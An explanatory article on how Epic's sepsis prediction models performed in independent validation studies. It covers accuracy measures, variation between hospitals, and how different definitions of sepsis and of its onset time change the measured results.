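# Hospital prediction models whose failures were found only after deployment: sepsis alerts, deterioration scores and the case for caution in AI triage

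## How hospital prediction models work and how their accuracy is measured

Hospital prediction models are computer programs that use a patient's electronic record to estimate how likely the patient is to become seriously ill within hours or days. Hospitals use them to help decide which patients a nurse or doctor should see first. A sepsis alert warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, while a deterioration score warns more generally that a patient on an ordinary ward may soon need intensive care or die. Many of the models in American hospitals come from Epic Systems, a company that sells electronic health records. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, put Epic's share of the inpatient market at 41.3% in 2025. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted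 it. The first large test by outside researchers, published in 2021, found the model much less accurate than Epic had reported.

### Sepsis, deterioration and the value of an early warning

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection, for instance in the lungs or urinary tract, runs out of control and damages the body's own organs. The 2016 international consensus definition, known as Sepsis-3, is "life-threatening organ dysfunction due to a dysregulated host response to infection" (quoted in Fixler, Oliaro and colleagues, *Alert to Action*, 2023). A patient may have a fever or an unusually low temperature, a fast pulse, rapid breathing or confusion, and blood tests may show failing kidneys or disturbed clotting. All of these signs have other possible causes. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) therefore treat sepsis as a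 clinical diagnosis that no single test should be used to confirm or exclude.

Sepsis is also common. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, give an estimate of 1.7 million adult hospitalizations a year in the United States and cite research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. Some observational studies have found a rise of 7% to 9% per hour, according to the 2026 review *Clinical Outcomes for Emergency Department Presentations of Sepsis*. Observational studies compare patients whom doctors happened to treat early with those they treated late. The two groups may differ in other ways, so the delay may not explain the whole difference in deaths.

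The same review describes a 2001 study that found far fewer deaths under an aggressive early treatment protocol, and three larger trials in 2014 and 2015 that found no survival gain from that protocol over less invasive care. In its current guidelines, the Society of Critical Care Medicine still recommends giving antimicrobial drugs ideally within one hour of recognition when sepsis is probable or the patient is in shock. It suggests a limit of three hours when sepsis is only possible and there is no shock. It rates the evidence for both time limits as very low certainty. It also recommends that hospitals screen acutely ill, high-risk patients, based on evidence of moderate certainty. Nobody knows precisely how many lives would be saved by treating sepsis an hour sooner, which limits what anyone can claim for an alert that arrives two or three hours early.

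Clinical deterioration is a broader category than sepsis, since a ward patient can also decline because of bleeding, heart failure or a blocked airway. According to Patel and colleagues, Epic's Deterioration Index predicts an unplanned transfer to intensive care or death on the ward, whatever the cause. Hospitals use scores like this to call a rapid response team or to have nurses check a patient more often.

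### From the record to the alert

A sepsis model draws on data that staff entered for other reasons. For the second version of Epic's model, Dutta and colleagues list age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments, medications, procedures and earlier use of care. Some of these inputs reflect what clinicians have already done. *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* (Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues, 2023) notes that an order for antimicrobials raised the tested model's score by an unknown amount, so part of a high score could reflect a doctor's existing suspicion of sepsis.

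Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model is a penalized logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score. The penalty keeps the weights small during fitting so that they do not reflect chance patterns in the training data. Version 2 is a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds together many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. A hospital can refit version 2 on its own historical records, which is called local retraining. Both versions produce a score between 0 and 100 for each patient every 15 minutes, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

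Each hospital chooses its own alert threshold, the score at or above which the system raises an alert. The studies of version 1 that Patel and colleagues pooled used thresholds of 5, 6 and 8. One hospital in the study by Schertz and colleagues used 10 and did not require staff to act on alerts.

Fixler and colleagues report that Ochsner Health, a hospital system based in Louisiana, used a sepsis score to sort patients into four bands of risk and interrupted staff only for the top two. A doctor who opened the chart to write an order or a note saw a message that the patient was at high or very high risk, with a prompt to start the sepsis protocol. The doctor could decline, for example by recording that the patient did not appear to have sepsis, which stopped the alerts for 24 hours. Nurses saw a different alert, with three questions about signs of infection and organ trouble. A nurse who answered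 yes to all three could order a lactate test (lactate in the blood rises when tissues lack oxygen) and start a timer visible to the whole team. Ochsner left out the emergency department because too little information was available at triage for the algorithm to assess risk accurately.

Over six months in 2022, nurses answered yes to all three questions for 237 patients. Staff started the protocol for 39, and for another 182 they recorded that the patient was already receiving appropriate care. The effect of an alert therefore also depends on how the hospital words it, who sees it and whether staff have already noticed the problem.

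A hospital can also run a model in silent mode, in which the software scores current patients and stores the scores without showing them to clinicians. This lets the hospital measure the model's accuracy before alerts change anyone's behaviour.

### One ward of 1,000 patients

Suppose a ward treats 1,000 patients and 70 of them develop sepsis, a rate of 7%, close to the 6.6% in the first large independent test of Epic's model. A simple way to measure a model's accuracy is to use one score for each patient: the highest before sepsis began or, for patients who never had it, the highest of the stay. Researchers call this a stay-level evaluation. A prediction-level evaluation instead judges every score separately by whether sepsis followed within a set time. A patient who stays two days receives 192 scores, so the two methods can give very different results for the same model.

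Now set a threshold at which the system flags 242 patients, of whom 56 have or will soon have sepsis and 186 will not.

**Sensitivity** is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. Here it flags 56 of the 70 patients with sepsis, or 80%, and misses the other 14. If staff rely on the alert to decide whom to see first, these 14 may be under-triaged, meaning treated less urgently than their condition requires.

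**Specificity** is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model correctly leaves alone: 744 of 930, again 80%.

**Positive predictive value (PPV)** is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, here 56 of 242, or 23%. Its inverse is the number needed to evaluate. Staff must check a little over four flagged patients, on average, to find one with sepsis.

All three figures change with the threshold. A higher threshold might flag only 82 patients, 35 of them with sepsis. PPV would then rise to 43%, but the model would miss half of the septic patients.

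The **AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it. The ward contains 70 × 930 = 65,100 such pairs. If the septic patient has the higher score in about 57,300 of them, the AUROC is 0.88. Random scores would give about 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. Patel and colleagues pooled the AUROC because it does not depend on the alert threshold and can therefore be compared between hospitals that set their alerts differently. However, it does not show how many alerts a hospital's nurses will receive, because that number depends on the threshold.

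An AUROC of 0.88 is good by the standards of the field, and yet three out of four flagged patients at the lower threshold do not have sepsis. The cause is arithmetic. Patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by about 13 to 1, so an error rate of 20% in the large group produces 186 false alarms, while a success rate of 80% in the small group produces only 56 true ones. In general:

PPV = (sensitivity × rate) ÷ [sensitivity × rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − rate)]

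where "rate" is the share of patients who develop sepsis. For half of the flagged patients on this ward to have sepsis, the model would have to flag septic patients about 13 times as readily as the rest. At a sensitivity of 60% that leaves room for false alarms in only 4.5% of the patients without sepsis.

Sepsis is rarer in the table's second ward, at 20 cases per 1,000. The model ranks patients just as well there, with the same sensitivity and specificity, but PPV falls to about 8%.

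| | 70 cases, lower threshold | 70 cases, higher threshold | 20 cases, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with sepsis | 56 | 35 | 16 |
| Flagged, without sepsis | 186 | 47 | 196 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 14 | 35 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Specificity | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| PPV | 23% | 43% | 8% |
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The same effect occurs in real hospitals. In Wong and colleagues' study of version 2, the model ranked patients better at MetroHealth in Cleveland than at Oregon Health & Science University (AUROC 0.92 against 0.85). But its PPV at the same sensitivity was lower at MetroHealth (20% against 26%), because sepsis was less than a third as common there.

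A model with a low PPV can still be useful. On the invented ward, a flagged patient is more than three times as likely to have sepsis as the average patient, and if each alert takes a nurse one minute to check at the bedside, four checks per case may be worthwhile. The same PPV is harder to justify if each alert leads to antibiotics, or if staff see so many false alarms that they stop reading the alerts, which clinicians call alert fatigue. Overall accuracy, the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, is a poor guide in either case. The 2026 guide *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* warns that it can mislead badly when the outcome is rare. On this ward, a program that never raised an alert would be 93% accurate.

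**Calibration** is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model assigns a 30% risk to each of 100 patients, about 30 of them should develop sepsis. If only 12 do, the model overstates the risk. It may still rank patients well, because the AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks and would not change if every one were halved. Calibration matters whenever a doctor reads the number as a probability. Dutta and colleagues caution against reading version 2 that way, since a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. A hospital has to use data from its own patients to find out what risk a given score corresponds to.

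### Four kinds of evaluation

These measures can come from very different kinds of study, and a good result in one kind does not carry over to the others.

In internal validation, the developer tests the model on data from the same sites or period used to build it. This checks whether the patterns it learned hold among similar patients. Patel and colleagues report that Epic trains its models on data from a small number of hospitals; its documentation for version 1 of the sepsis model gives an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. That documentation is available to hospitals that buy the software but not to the public.

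External validation tests whether a finished model is still accurate on patients from other hospitals or another period. People independent of the developer usually run it. Local retraining makes it a little harder to say whether a test is external. Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 at Mass General Brigham in Boston after retraining it on the health system's records from early 2023. The test patients came from March to August 2024, so the test covered a new period at the same hospitals. Its results can help Mass General Brigham predict how the model will perform there, but they are less useful to a hospital that has not retrained the model.

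An impact study tests whether using the model changes care or outcomes. The strongest design randomly assigns patients or wards to have the alert or not. A weaker design compares a hospital before and after it switched the alert on, so improvements with other causes can look like effects of the software. Accuracy studies cannot replace either design. Wong and colleagues state that they did not design their study to measure effects on outcomes such as mortality, and the 2026 review *Impact of manual sepsis screening in hospitalized adult patients* notes that automated sepsis screening has not consistently improved care or patient outcomes.

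Prospective monitoring repeats the measurement as new patients arrive, to check whether the model still works as patients, laboratory tests and treatment habits change. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first hospitalization for COVID-19, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) suggest that the cause may have been dataset shift, meaning that the mix of patients had changed from the one used to build the model. Monitoring can be simple. Dutta and colleagues recalculated the AUROC for each week of their study and found no decline, though the study covered less than six months.

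### The two versions and their users

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018. According to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021), University of Michigan researchers published the first large independent test online on June 21, 2021, and found an AUROC of 0.63. Epic released version 2 in November 2022. It was tested in the emergency department of one safety-net hospital in 2025. On February 27, 2026, Wong and colleagues published the first independent test of version 2 across several health systems, and it performed better than version 1 at all four. For each version, about three years passed between release and the first large independent test.

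Two papers give user counts from Epic. Dutta and colleagues report that 125 health care organizations used version 1 and 78 used version 2 in May 2025. Wong and colleagues report that 95 organizations used version 2 in August 2025 and more than 100 still used version 1. An organization can be a single hospital or a large chain, and the 95 on version 2 represented 731 hospitals, an average of nearly eight each. The version 1 figure comes without a hospital count, so it is unclear which version covered more patients that summer.

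## The first independent tests of the Epic Sepsis Model

University of Michigan researchers published the first large independent test of version 1 in June 2021. By then the model had 170 customers with hundreds of hospitals, by Epic's own count, reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Epic had built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

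### The Michigan study

The Michigan researchers reviewed the records of adults admitted to Michigan Medicine, the university's health system in Ann Arbor, between December 6, 2018, and October 20, 2019. The records covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays. The researchers' definition of sepsis combined the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) with a second test, which required a diagnosis code along with signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction within six hours of one another. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 6.6%.

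Scored once per hospital stay, the model had an AUROC of 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64), where 0.5 is chance. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its documentation. The model was also poorly calibrated.

News coverage often misreported the AUROC. MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021) said the model classified patients correctly 63% of the time, but that describes accuracy, a different measure. At the threshold the researchers used, the alert classified about 80% of stays correctly, a smaller share than if it had never fired.

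The threshold was a score of 6, which lay within Epic's recommended range and which Michigan Medicine had itself adopted. At that setting the model flagged 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. The rest of the picture follows by subtraction:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
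| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity is 843 ÷ 2,552, or 33%. PPV is 843 ÷ 6,971, or 12%, so staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Specificity is 29,775 ÷ 35,903, or 83%. Of the patients the model did not flag, 95% did not develop sepsis, which is only slightly higher than the 93% of all patients who did not develop it.

The model did better than chance. Of the 6,971 stays it flagged, 843 involved sepsis, compared with about 463 expected in a random selection of the same size. But a score that finds less than twice as many cases as random selection, and misses two in three, is a weak basis for deciding which patients to see first.

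### Thirty-eight patients for one late treatment

Sensitivity and PPV count every septic patient the model flags as a success, including those whom doctors are already treating. The Michigan researchers therefore also counted the flagged patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, and found 183. The other 660 flagged patients with sepsis received timely antibiotics, which an alert could at most have brought forward a little. The model flagged 6,971 patients in all, or 38 for every septic patient whose treatment was late.

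The ratio of 38 to 1 is a better guide to the model's usefulness than the AUROC. Two models could both have an AUROC of 0.63 even if one gave its high scores to septic patients whom doctors had already recognised and the other gave them to septic patients whom everyone had overlooked. The AUROC measures how well the scores separate septic patients from non-septic ones, regardless of what staff already know. Hospitals install alerts to find the overlooked patients. The ratio shows how many patients staff would have had to check for each case in which an alert could have given them new information.

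Whether 38 flagged patients per late case is too many depends on how long each check takes and whether it helps. Over the study's 319 days, the model flagged about 22 stays a day across the whole hospital, and about four a week were septic patients treated late. If a nurse needed five minutes to check each flagged patient, the hospital would spend about three hours of nursing time per late case. Many hospitals would gladly accept that if the checks reliably led to earlier treatment, but the study could not show that they would. Some antibiotics may have been late for reasons an alert would not fix, such as an unclear diagnosis or a slow pharmacy. The figure of 38 also holds only if staff respond to just the first alert for each patient, whereas the model issues a new score every 15 minutes. In an email to MedCity News, Andrew Wong, the study's first author, described the alerts as frequent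 and their benefit over usual practice as minimal.

The 183 cases also appear in the coverage as "7%", which is their share of all 2,552 hospital stays with sepsis. MedCity News presented it as the share of clinicians' missed cases that the model caught, which would be a much worse result for the model and is not supported by the figure.

### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the study in a statement that the journalist Jercich quoted in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company called the Michigan configuration hypothetical and argued that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital must do before deploying the model. Epic said that a threshold of 6 was low and suited a rapid response team that "wants to cast a wide net", and that attending doctors and ward nurses should have a higher threshold and fewer false alarms. It added that a low threshold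 will also catch patients who are deteriorating for reasons other than sepsis, so some false alarms concern people who do need attention.

Each hospital does have to choose a threshold, and one setting need not suit every user, but this argument does not change the main findings. Raising the threshold above 6 would not catch any of the 67% of septic patients the model missed at that setting, because a higher threshold flags only patients whom a lower one also flags. The threshold also cannot explain the gap between the AUROC of 0.63 and Epic's own 0.76 to 0.83, because the AUROC does not depend on it. Michigan Medicine had adopted the setting, so "hypothetical" is a poor description of it.

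Epic argued that the model, used in real time, would probably have identified 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed". The researchers cited the same number as evidence of how little the model added to ordinary care. They differ over whether to compare it with zero or with the 6,971 hospital stays the model flagged to reach it.

The company also pointed to a preprint from the University of Colorado Health, in which researchers found the model more accurate than the early warning score they were using. That result is compatible with Michigan's, since a model can beat an older score and still be poor. The Michigan researchers had also complained of an "underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents". Epic replied that hospital administrators can see the full formula and its inputs, and that customers can read its accuracy figures on a company website.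 Both descriptions can be accurate, because outside scientists did not have the access that customers had.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the study's authors, accepted that Epic's own analysis was not wrong. "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis," he said. Epic had identified sepsis cases from hospital billing codes and dated each case from the moment a clinician intervened, which Singh considered too imprecise to be useful to a hospital or its patients. On this account, Epic's 0.76 to 0.83 and the study's 0.63 are both correct, because they are based on different definitions of when sepsis begins and what counts as a case.

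The definition is not the whole explanation, however, because in later studies version 1 performed differently across hospitals even when researchers used a single definition.

### Nine hospitals in one network

Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance*, tested version 1 at nine hospitals that belong to the same network. They used more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. Patel and colleagues later obtained the figures for each hospital from Lyons's team. Here they are in order of how common sepsis was:

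| Hospital | Encounters | Sepsis rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |

The model's performance did not reach the lower end of Epic's range at any of the nine hospitals. At hospitals A and B, which together account for 41% of the encounters, it ranked patients little better than chance.

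The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that Lyons and colleagues found the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses at once and more patients with cancer. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

Anand Habib, a San Francisco physician, had described a case of this kind in a podcast interview that MedCity News reported. His patient had a rapidly worsening lung disease that left him short of breath with a fast heart rate. The system flagged him as possibly septic two or three times a day. The alerts distressed the nurses, who wondered each time whether they were failing him.

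The table supports the pattern less firmly than the summary suggests. Hospitals A and B differ greatly from the others, with the most sepsis and the lowest accuracy. Among the other seven, the sepsis rate explains little of the difference in accuracy. Hospital E had twice the rate of hospital C but nearly the same AUROC, and hospital H, with a rate in the middle of the range, had the lowest AUROC of the seven. Sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses probably occur together at the large referral centers, so data from nine hospitals can't show which of the three matters most. The study period also included the worst of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the mix of patients was unusual everywhere.

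Lyons and colleagues concluded that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients, although their positive predictive value could still be low there because sepsis is rarer.

It is also unclear which network this was. Patel and colleagues list all nine hospitals under Oregon Health & Science University, but that is probably Lyons's employer rather than where the patients were treated. Wong and colleagues say the university's contribution to their 2026 study came from a single academic center. Researchers from Washington University and Michigan also worked on the nine-hospital study, so the patients may have come from elsewhere.

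The location matters because the evidence on version 1 is narrower than it looks. Patel and colleagues' pooled estimate for the model counts eleven sites, but two of them are studies from the same Michigan hospital. The other nine are the hospitals described here. The second Michigan study found an AUROC of 0.62 across 77,582 hospital stays, which confirms the first result on a larger sample, though the two study periods partly overlap.

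### Two emergency departments in Houston

Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested version 1 in a different setting, the emergency departments of two public hospitals in Houston, where most patients are Hispanic or Black and many are poor. They examined all 145,885 adult visits in 2023. They evaluated the alert, which appeared only if the score had reached 6 and a clinician opened the patient's chart, whereas Michigan's researchers had evaluated the score.

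The alert appeared in 7,183 visits, or 4.9%. Of these patients, 2,253 had sepsis at some point during their stay, while another 3,180 septic patients had no alert. Over the whole stay, sensitivity was 41% and PPV was 31%. Both are higher than at Michigan, and the PPV is more than eight times the overall sepsis rate of 3.7%.

The timing of the alerts undermines this result. The alert appeared before sepsis began in half of the 2,253 cases and afterwards in the other half, so the median lead time was zero. A late alert can still help if nobody has noticed the patient, but Ostermayer and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if a doctor had ordered both a blood culture and antibiotics, so somebody suspected an infection at some stage in every case.

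The researchers then counted only sepsis that began within six hours after an alert, the window that Epic recommends. This left 550 true alerts, and sensitivity fell to 14.7% and PPV to 7.6%, which are the paper's headline figures. The sensitivity is 550 ÷ 3,730, but the 3,730 leaves out 1,703 flagged patients whose sepsis fell outside the window. With all 5,433 septic patients in the denominator, sensitivity would be 10%. The PPV is too low, because it counts the same 1,703 patients as false alarms although they all had sepsis. Elsewhere the paper reports 1,126 alerts six hours or less before sepsis, which is inconsistent with 550 and would put PPV at about 16%. The median lead time does not depend on this discrepancy and is the more solid finding.

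Ostermayer and colleagues also compared the alert with a simulated one that fired at random. The random alert had a sensitivity of 1.3% in the six-hour window, far below that of the real one. They point out that the two had similar specificity. When sepsis is rare, any rule that flags about 5% of visits will not flag about 95% of patients without sepsis, so the similar specificity is little evidence of how well the model works.

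The alert was live throughout the year, and it may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis. That would make the alert look more accurate than it was. Ostermayer and colleagues did not have the data to determine whether the alert improved patients' outcomes.

### Transportability

Transportability is how well a model keeps its accuracy for patients, hospitals or years that were not in its development data. Even when the software runs exactly as designed, with the same formula and weights, it can be much less accurate in one hospital than in another.

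The mix of patients is one cause. A hypothetical model might rank a septic patient above a person with a sprained ankle 95% of the time, and above a person with advanced cancer 60% of the time. In a hospital where half the patients without sepsis have sprained ankles and half have advanced cancer, its AUROC is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60, or about 0.78. In a hospital where 90% of them have advanced cancer, it is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.60, or about 0.64. The model's accuracy with each kind of patient is the same in both hospitals, but fewer of the comparisons in the second are easy.

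Hospitals also differ in how often nurses chart vital signs and how fast laboratories return results, and a model can use only the data staff have entered. Wong and colleagues give an example from version 2, which cannot make reliable predictions in the first hour of a visit unless a complete blood count is available. At Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, 9.8% of septic patients met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and without the test, compared with 30.1% at Michigan. For these patients, the model could not make a reliable prediction before sepsis set in, largely because of when the blood test was done and how ill they were on arrival.

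Medical practice matters too, especially for version 1, which counts an order for antibiotics as a sign of sepsis. Where doctors order antibiotics only on strong suspicion, the order is good evidence of sepsis. Where surgeons give them routinely to prevent infection, it is much weaker evidence, but the formula adds the same number of points. Wong and colleagues list the use of antibiotics as an input among the likely reasons for version 1's poor results, along with Epic's definition of sepsis cases and limited generalizability. Practice also changes over time, and the hospitals in Houston were using the model in 2023, although it was trained on patients treated between 2013 and 2015.

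Researchers knew little about which of these differences matter most. Futoma (2021) observed that researchers increasingly expected clinical models to be externally validated, but that few had studied what makes a model keep working well in a new place.

Wong and colleagues' 2026 study of version 2 provides the best evidence on how much version 1's accuracy depends on the hospital. While version 2 produced the alerts, version 1 kept running in the background at all four health systems, and the researchers scored both by the same Sepsis-3 criteria. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the systems. The higher figure is slightly above the top of the range that Epic had reported. Some of the difference from the 2021 result may be due to differences in the patients, since the 2026 study included people who went home from the emergency department, while the earlier one covered only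 those admitted.

With the definition held constant, the AUROC varied by 0.19 between hospitals. It varied by 0.18 across the hospitals in Lyons and colleagues' network. The gap between Michigan's first result and Epic's figures was 0.13 to 0.20. Singh's explanation, that the two sides had defined sepsis differently, may well be correct for Michigan, but differences between hospitals are large enough to produce a gap of that size on their own. No study has separated the two causes. A hospital that read Epic's documentation in 2019 could learn whether it would resemble the system at 0.84 or hospital A at 0.54 only by testing the model on its own patients.

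PPV varied less. At a sensitivity of 60%, it was between 7% and 14% at the four systems, so even the system with the highest PPV would have had to check about seven flagged patients for each case of sepsis found. Hospitals where version 1 had a good AUROC still had many false alarms.

In *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, the editorial that accompanied the Michigan study, Habib, Lin and Grant (2021) argued that models that succeed in one place or period may fail in another. Fierce Healthcare reported that they wanted health systems to employ data scientists to test such models locally, much as clinicians adapt national treatment guidelines to their own patients. They expected local testing to become harder, and perhaps impossible for a hospital, with machine-learning tools more complex than version 1. Developers would then bear more of the responsibility and would have to publish a model's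 accuracy, its inputs and the settings in which they had tested it, or else supply code and data to anyone who wanted to check it. In 2022 Epic released version 2, a more complex machine-learning tool.

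## What counts as sepsis, and when it begins

To measure how well a model predicts sepsis, researchers need to know which patients had it and at what hour it began. Because no blood test or scan can establish either, they apply a written rule to each patient's record after the stay is over, and they disagree about which rule to use. Singh blamed such a disagreement for the gap between Michigan's result and Epic's own.

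### A syndrome without a test

*Unpacking Prevalence and Dichotomy in Quick Sequential Organ Failure Assessment* explains that sepsis is a syndrome with no gold-standard test. Doctors can confirm a heart attack, by contrast, by measuring a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. Each part of the definition of sepsis can be uncertain. Cultures may grow nothing even when a patient is infected, kidneys also fail from dehydration, and nobody can directly observe that an infection caused the organ failure. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes how hard it is to know which infected patients can go home with antibiotics and which may need intensive care.

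The first consensus definition, in 1991, equated sepsis with the systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS). A patient has SIRS with at least two of four signs: a temperature above 38°C or below 36°C, a pulse above 90, more than 20 breaths a minute, and an abnormal white blood cell count. Many people with a bad cold would qualify, and the definition failed to separate sepsis from uncomplicated infections. Schertz and colleagues cite pooled results in which SIRS had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 26%, judged against the 2016 definition, Sepsis-3.

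Sepsis-3 defines sepsis by organ failure, measured with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which gives points for problems in the lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys. SOFA requires laboratory results, so the guidelines added qSOFA, a quick bedside version. According to *Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock*, qSOFA gives one point each for confusion, a systolic blood pressure of 100 or less and a breathing rate of at least 22, and two points signal danger. qSOFA is less sensitive than SIRS but more specific, with a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 72%.

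In research on thousands of records, which patients count as septic depends on the rule used to define sepsis. For that kind of research, Singh was too optimistic when he told the University of Michigan in 2021 that sepsis is "something we can know occurs with certainty after the fact".

### Four definitions and their time zeros

The simplest rule defines sepsis by billing codes, as Epic did for version 1. Billing practices differ between hospitals and departments. The codes also don't include a time of day, so Epic set time zero at the clinician's intervention, such as an order for antibiotics or laboratory tests. In Singh's view, Epic had in effect built a model to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when.

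Sepsis-3 requires a suspected infection and organ failure close together in time. Wong and colleagues turned this into a rule a computer can apply. A patient has a suspected infection if staff order a culture of a body fluid and give at least two doses of antibiotics, the first between 72 hours before the culture order and 24 hours after it. The patient has sepsis if their SOFA score also rises by at least two points between 48 hours before the suspected infection and 24 hours after it.

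Medicare uses the SEP-1 measure to judge how hospitals treat sepsis. The versions that researchers apply to patient records require two SIRS signs and one sign of organ failure. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) required both criteria to be met within six hours of each other and counted sepsis as beginning when the second was met.

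The CDC designed its Adult Sepsis Event to count cases across many hospitals. It requires a blood culture, organ failure and at least four days of antibiotics that start within two days of the culture. The four-day minimum excludes patients whose doctors start antibiotics as a precaution and stop them when the suspected infection turns out to be something else.

Studies that use the same definition of sepsis can still differ on time zero, the moment sepsis is taken to begin. Under Sepsis-3, Dutta and colleagues set time zero at the culture or the antibiotics, Ostermayer and colleagues at the rise in the SOFA score, and Wong and colleagues when the patient first met all the criteria. For the Adult Sepsis Event, Dutta and colleagues used the earliest of the culture, the antibiotics and the organ failure, while Schertz and colleagues set time zero 15 minutes before the doctor's first order.

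### The same alert under each rule

Suppose a 72-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department at 8:00 with a cough, a pulse of 108 and a breathing rate of 24 breaths a minute. Her pulse and breathing rate count as two SIRS signs. At 10:00 a doctor suspects pneumonia and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. At 11:00 her sepsis score reaches the threshold and triggers the alert. At 13:00 a blood test shows that her kidneys are failing, which raises her SOFA score by two points. She recovers, her doctors stop the antibiotics after three days, and the hospital bills the stay as pneumonia.

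| Rule | Sepsis? | Time zero | The alert at 11:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing codes | No | None | False alarm |
| Sepsis-3, dated from the orders | Yes | 10:00 | One hour late |
| Sepsis-3, dated from the organ failure | Yes | 13:00 | Two hours early |
| SEP-1 | Yes | 13:00 | Two hours early |
| Adult Sepsis Event | No | None | False alarm |

The last row would count as a true case if the patient had received a fourth day of antibiotics. By Dutta's rule, time zero would then be 10:00 and the alert would be an hour late. The first row would change in the same way if the billing office had chosen a sepsis code. A late alert usually counts as a missed case, because most studies ignore scores after time zero.

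The woman's care is the same in every row. Her doctor suspected an infection and ordered treatment an hour before the alert, so the alert was of little use to her, even though it counts as early under two of the rules.

Doctors also tend to act before a patient meets the formal criteria. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels*, researchers gave 153 clinicians at three medical centers written descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Eight cases are few, and reading a case description is easier than noticing a patient on a busy ward, but the result still casts doubt on lead times measured against Sepsis-3. In Wong and colleagues' study, version 2's median lead over the full criteria was under seven hours at two of the four health systems (1.9 hours at Emory and 4.2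 at MetroHealth).

### One model, three definitions

Dutta and colleagues measured the effect of the definition by scoring the same patients three times. They ran version 2 on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham's nine hospitals. The model ran in silent mode, so it could not prompt clinicians to order the cultures and antibiotics that the definitions rely on.

| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
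|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| Of these, emergency visits without admission | 374 | 44 | 6 |
| Median time from arrival to time zero | 4.1 hours | 5.8 hours | 1.7 hours |
| AUROC, all visits | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| AUROC, patients admitted from the emergency department | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| PPV | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median lead time | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

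The PPV and lead times are for thresholds that balance missed cases against false alarms. For Sepsis-3, that threshold was a score of 9, at which the model flagged 21% of all visits and caught 82% of those with sepsis.

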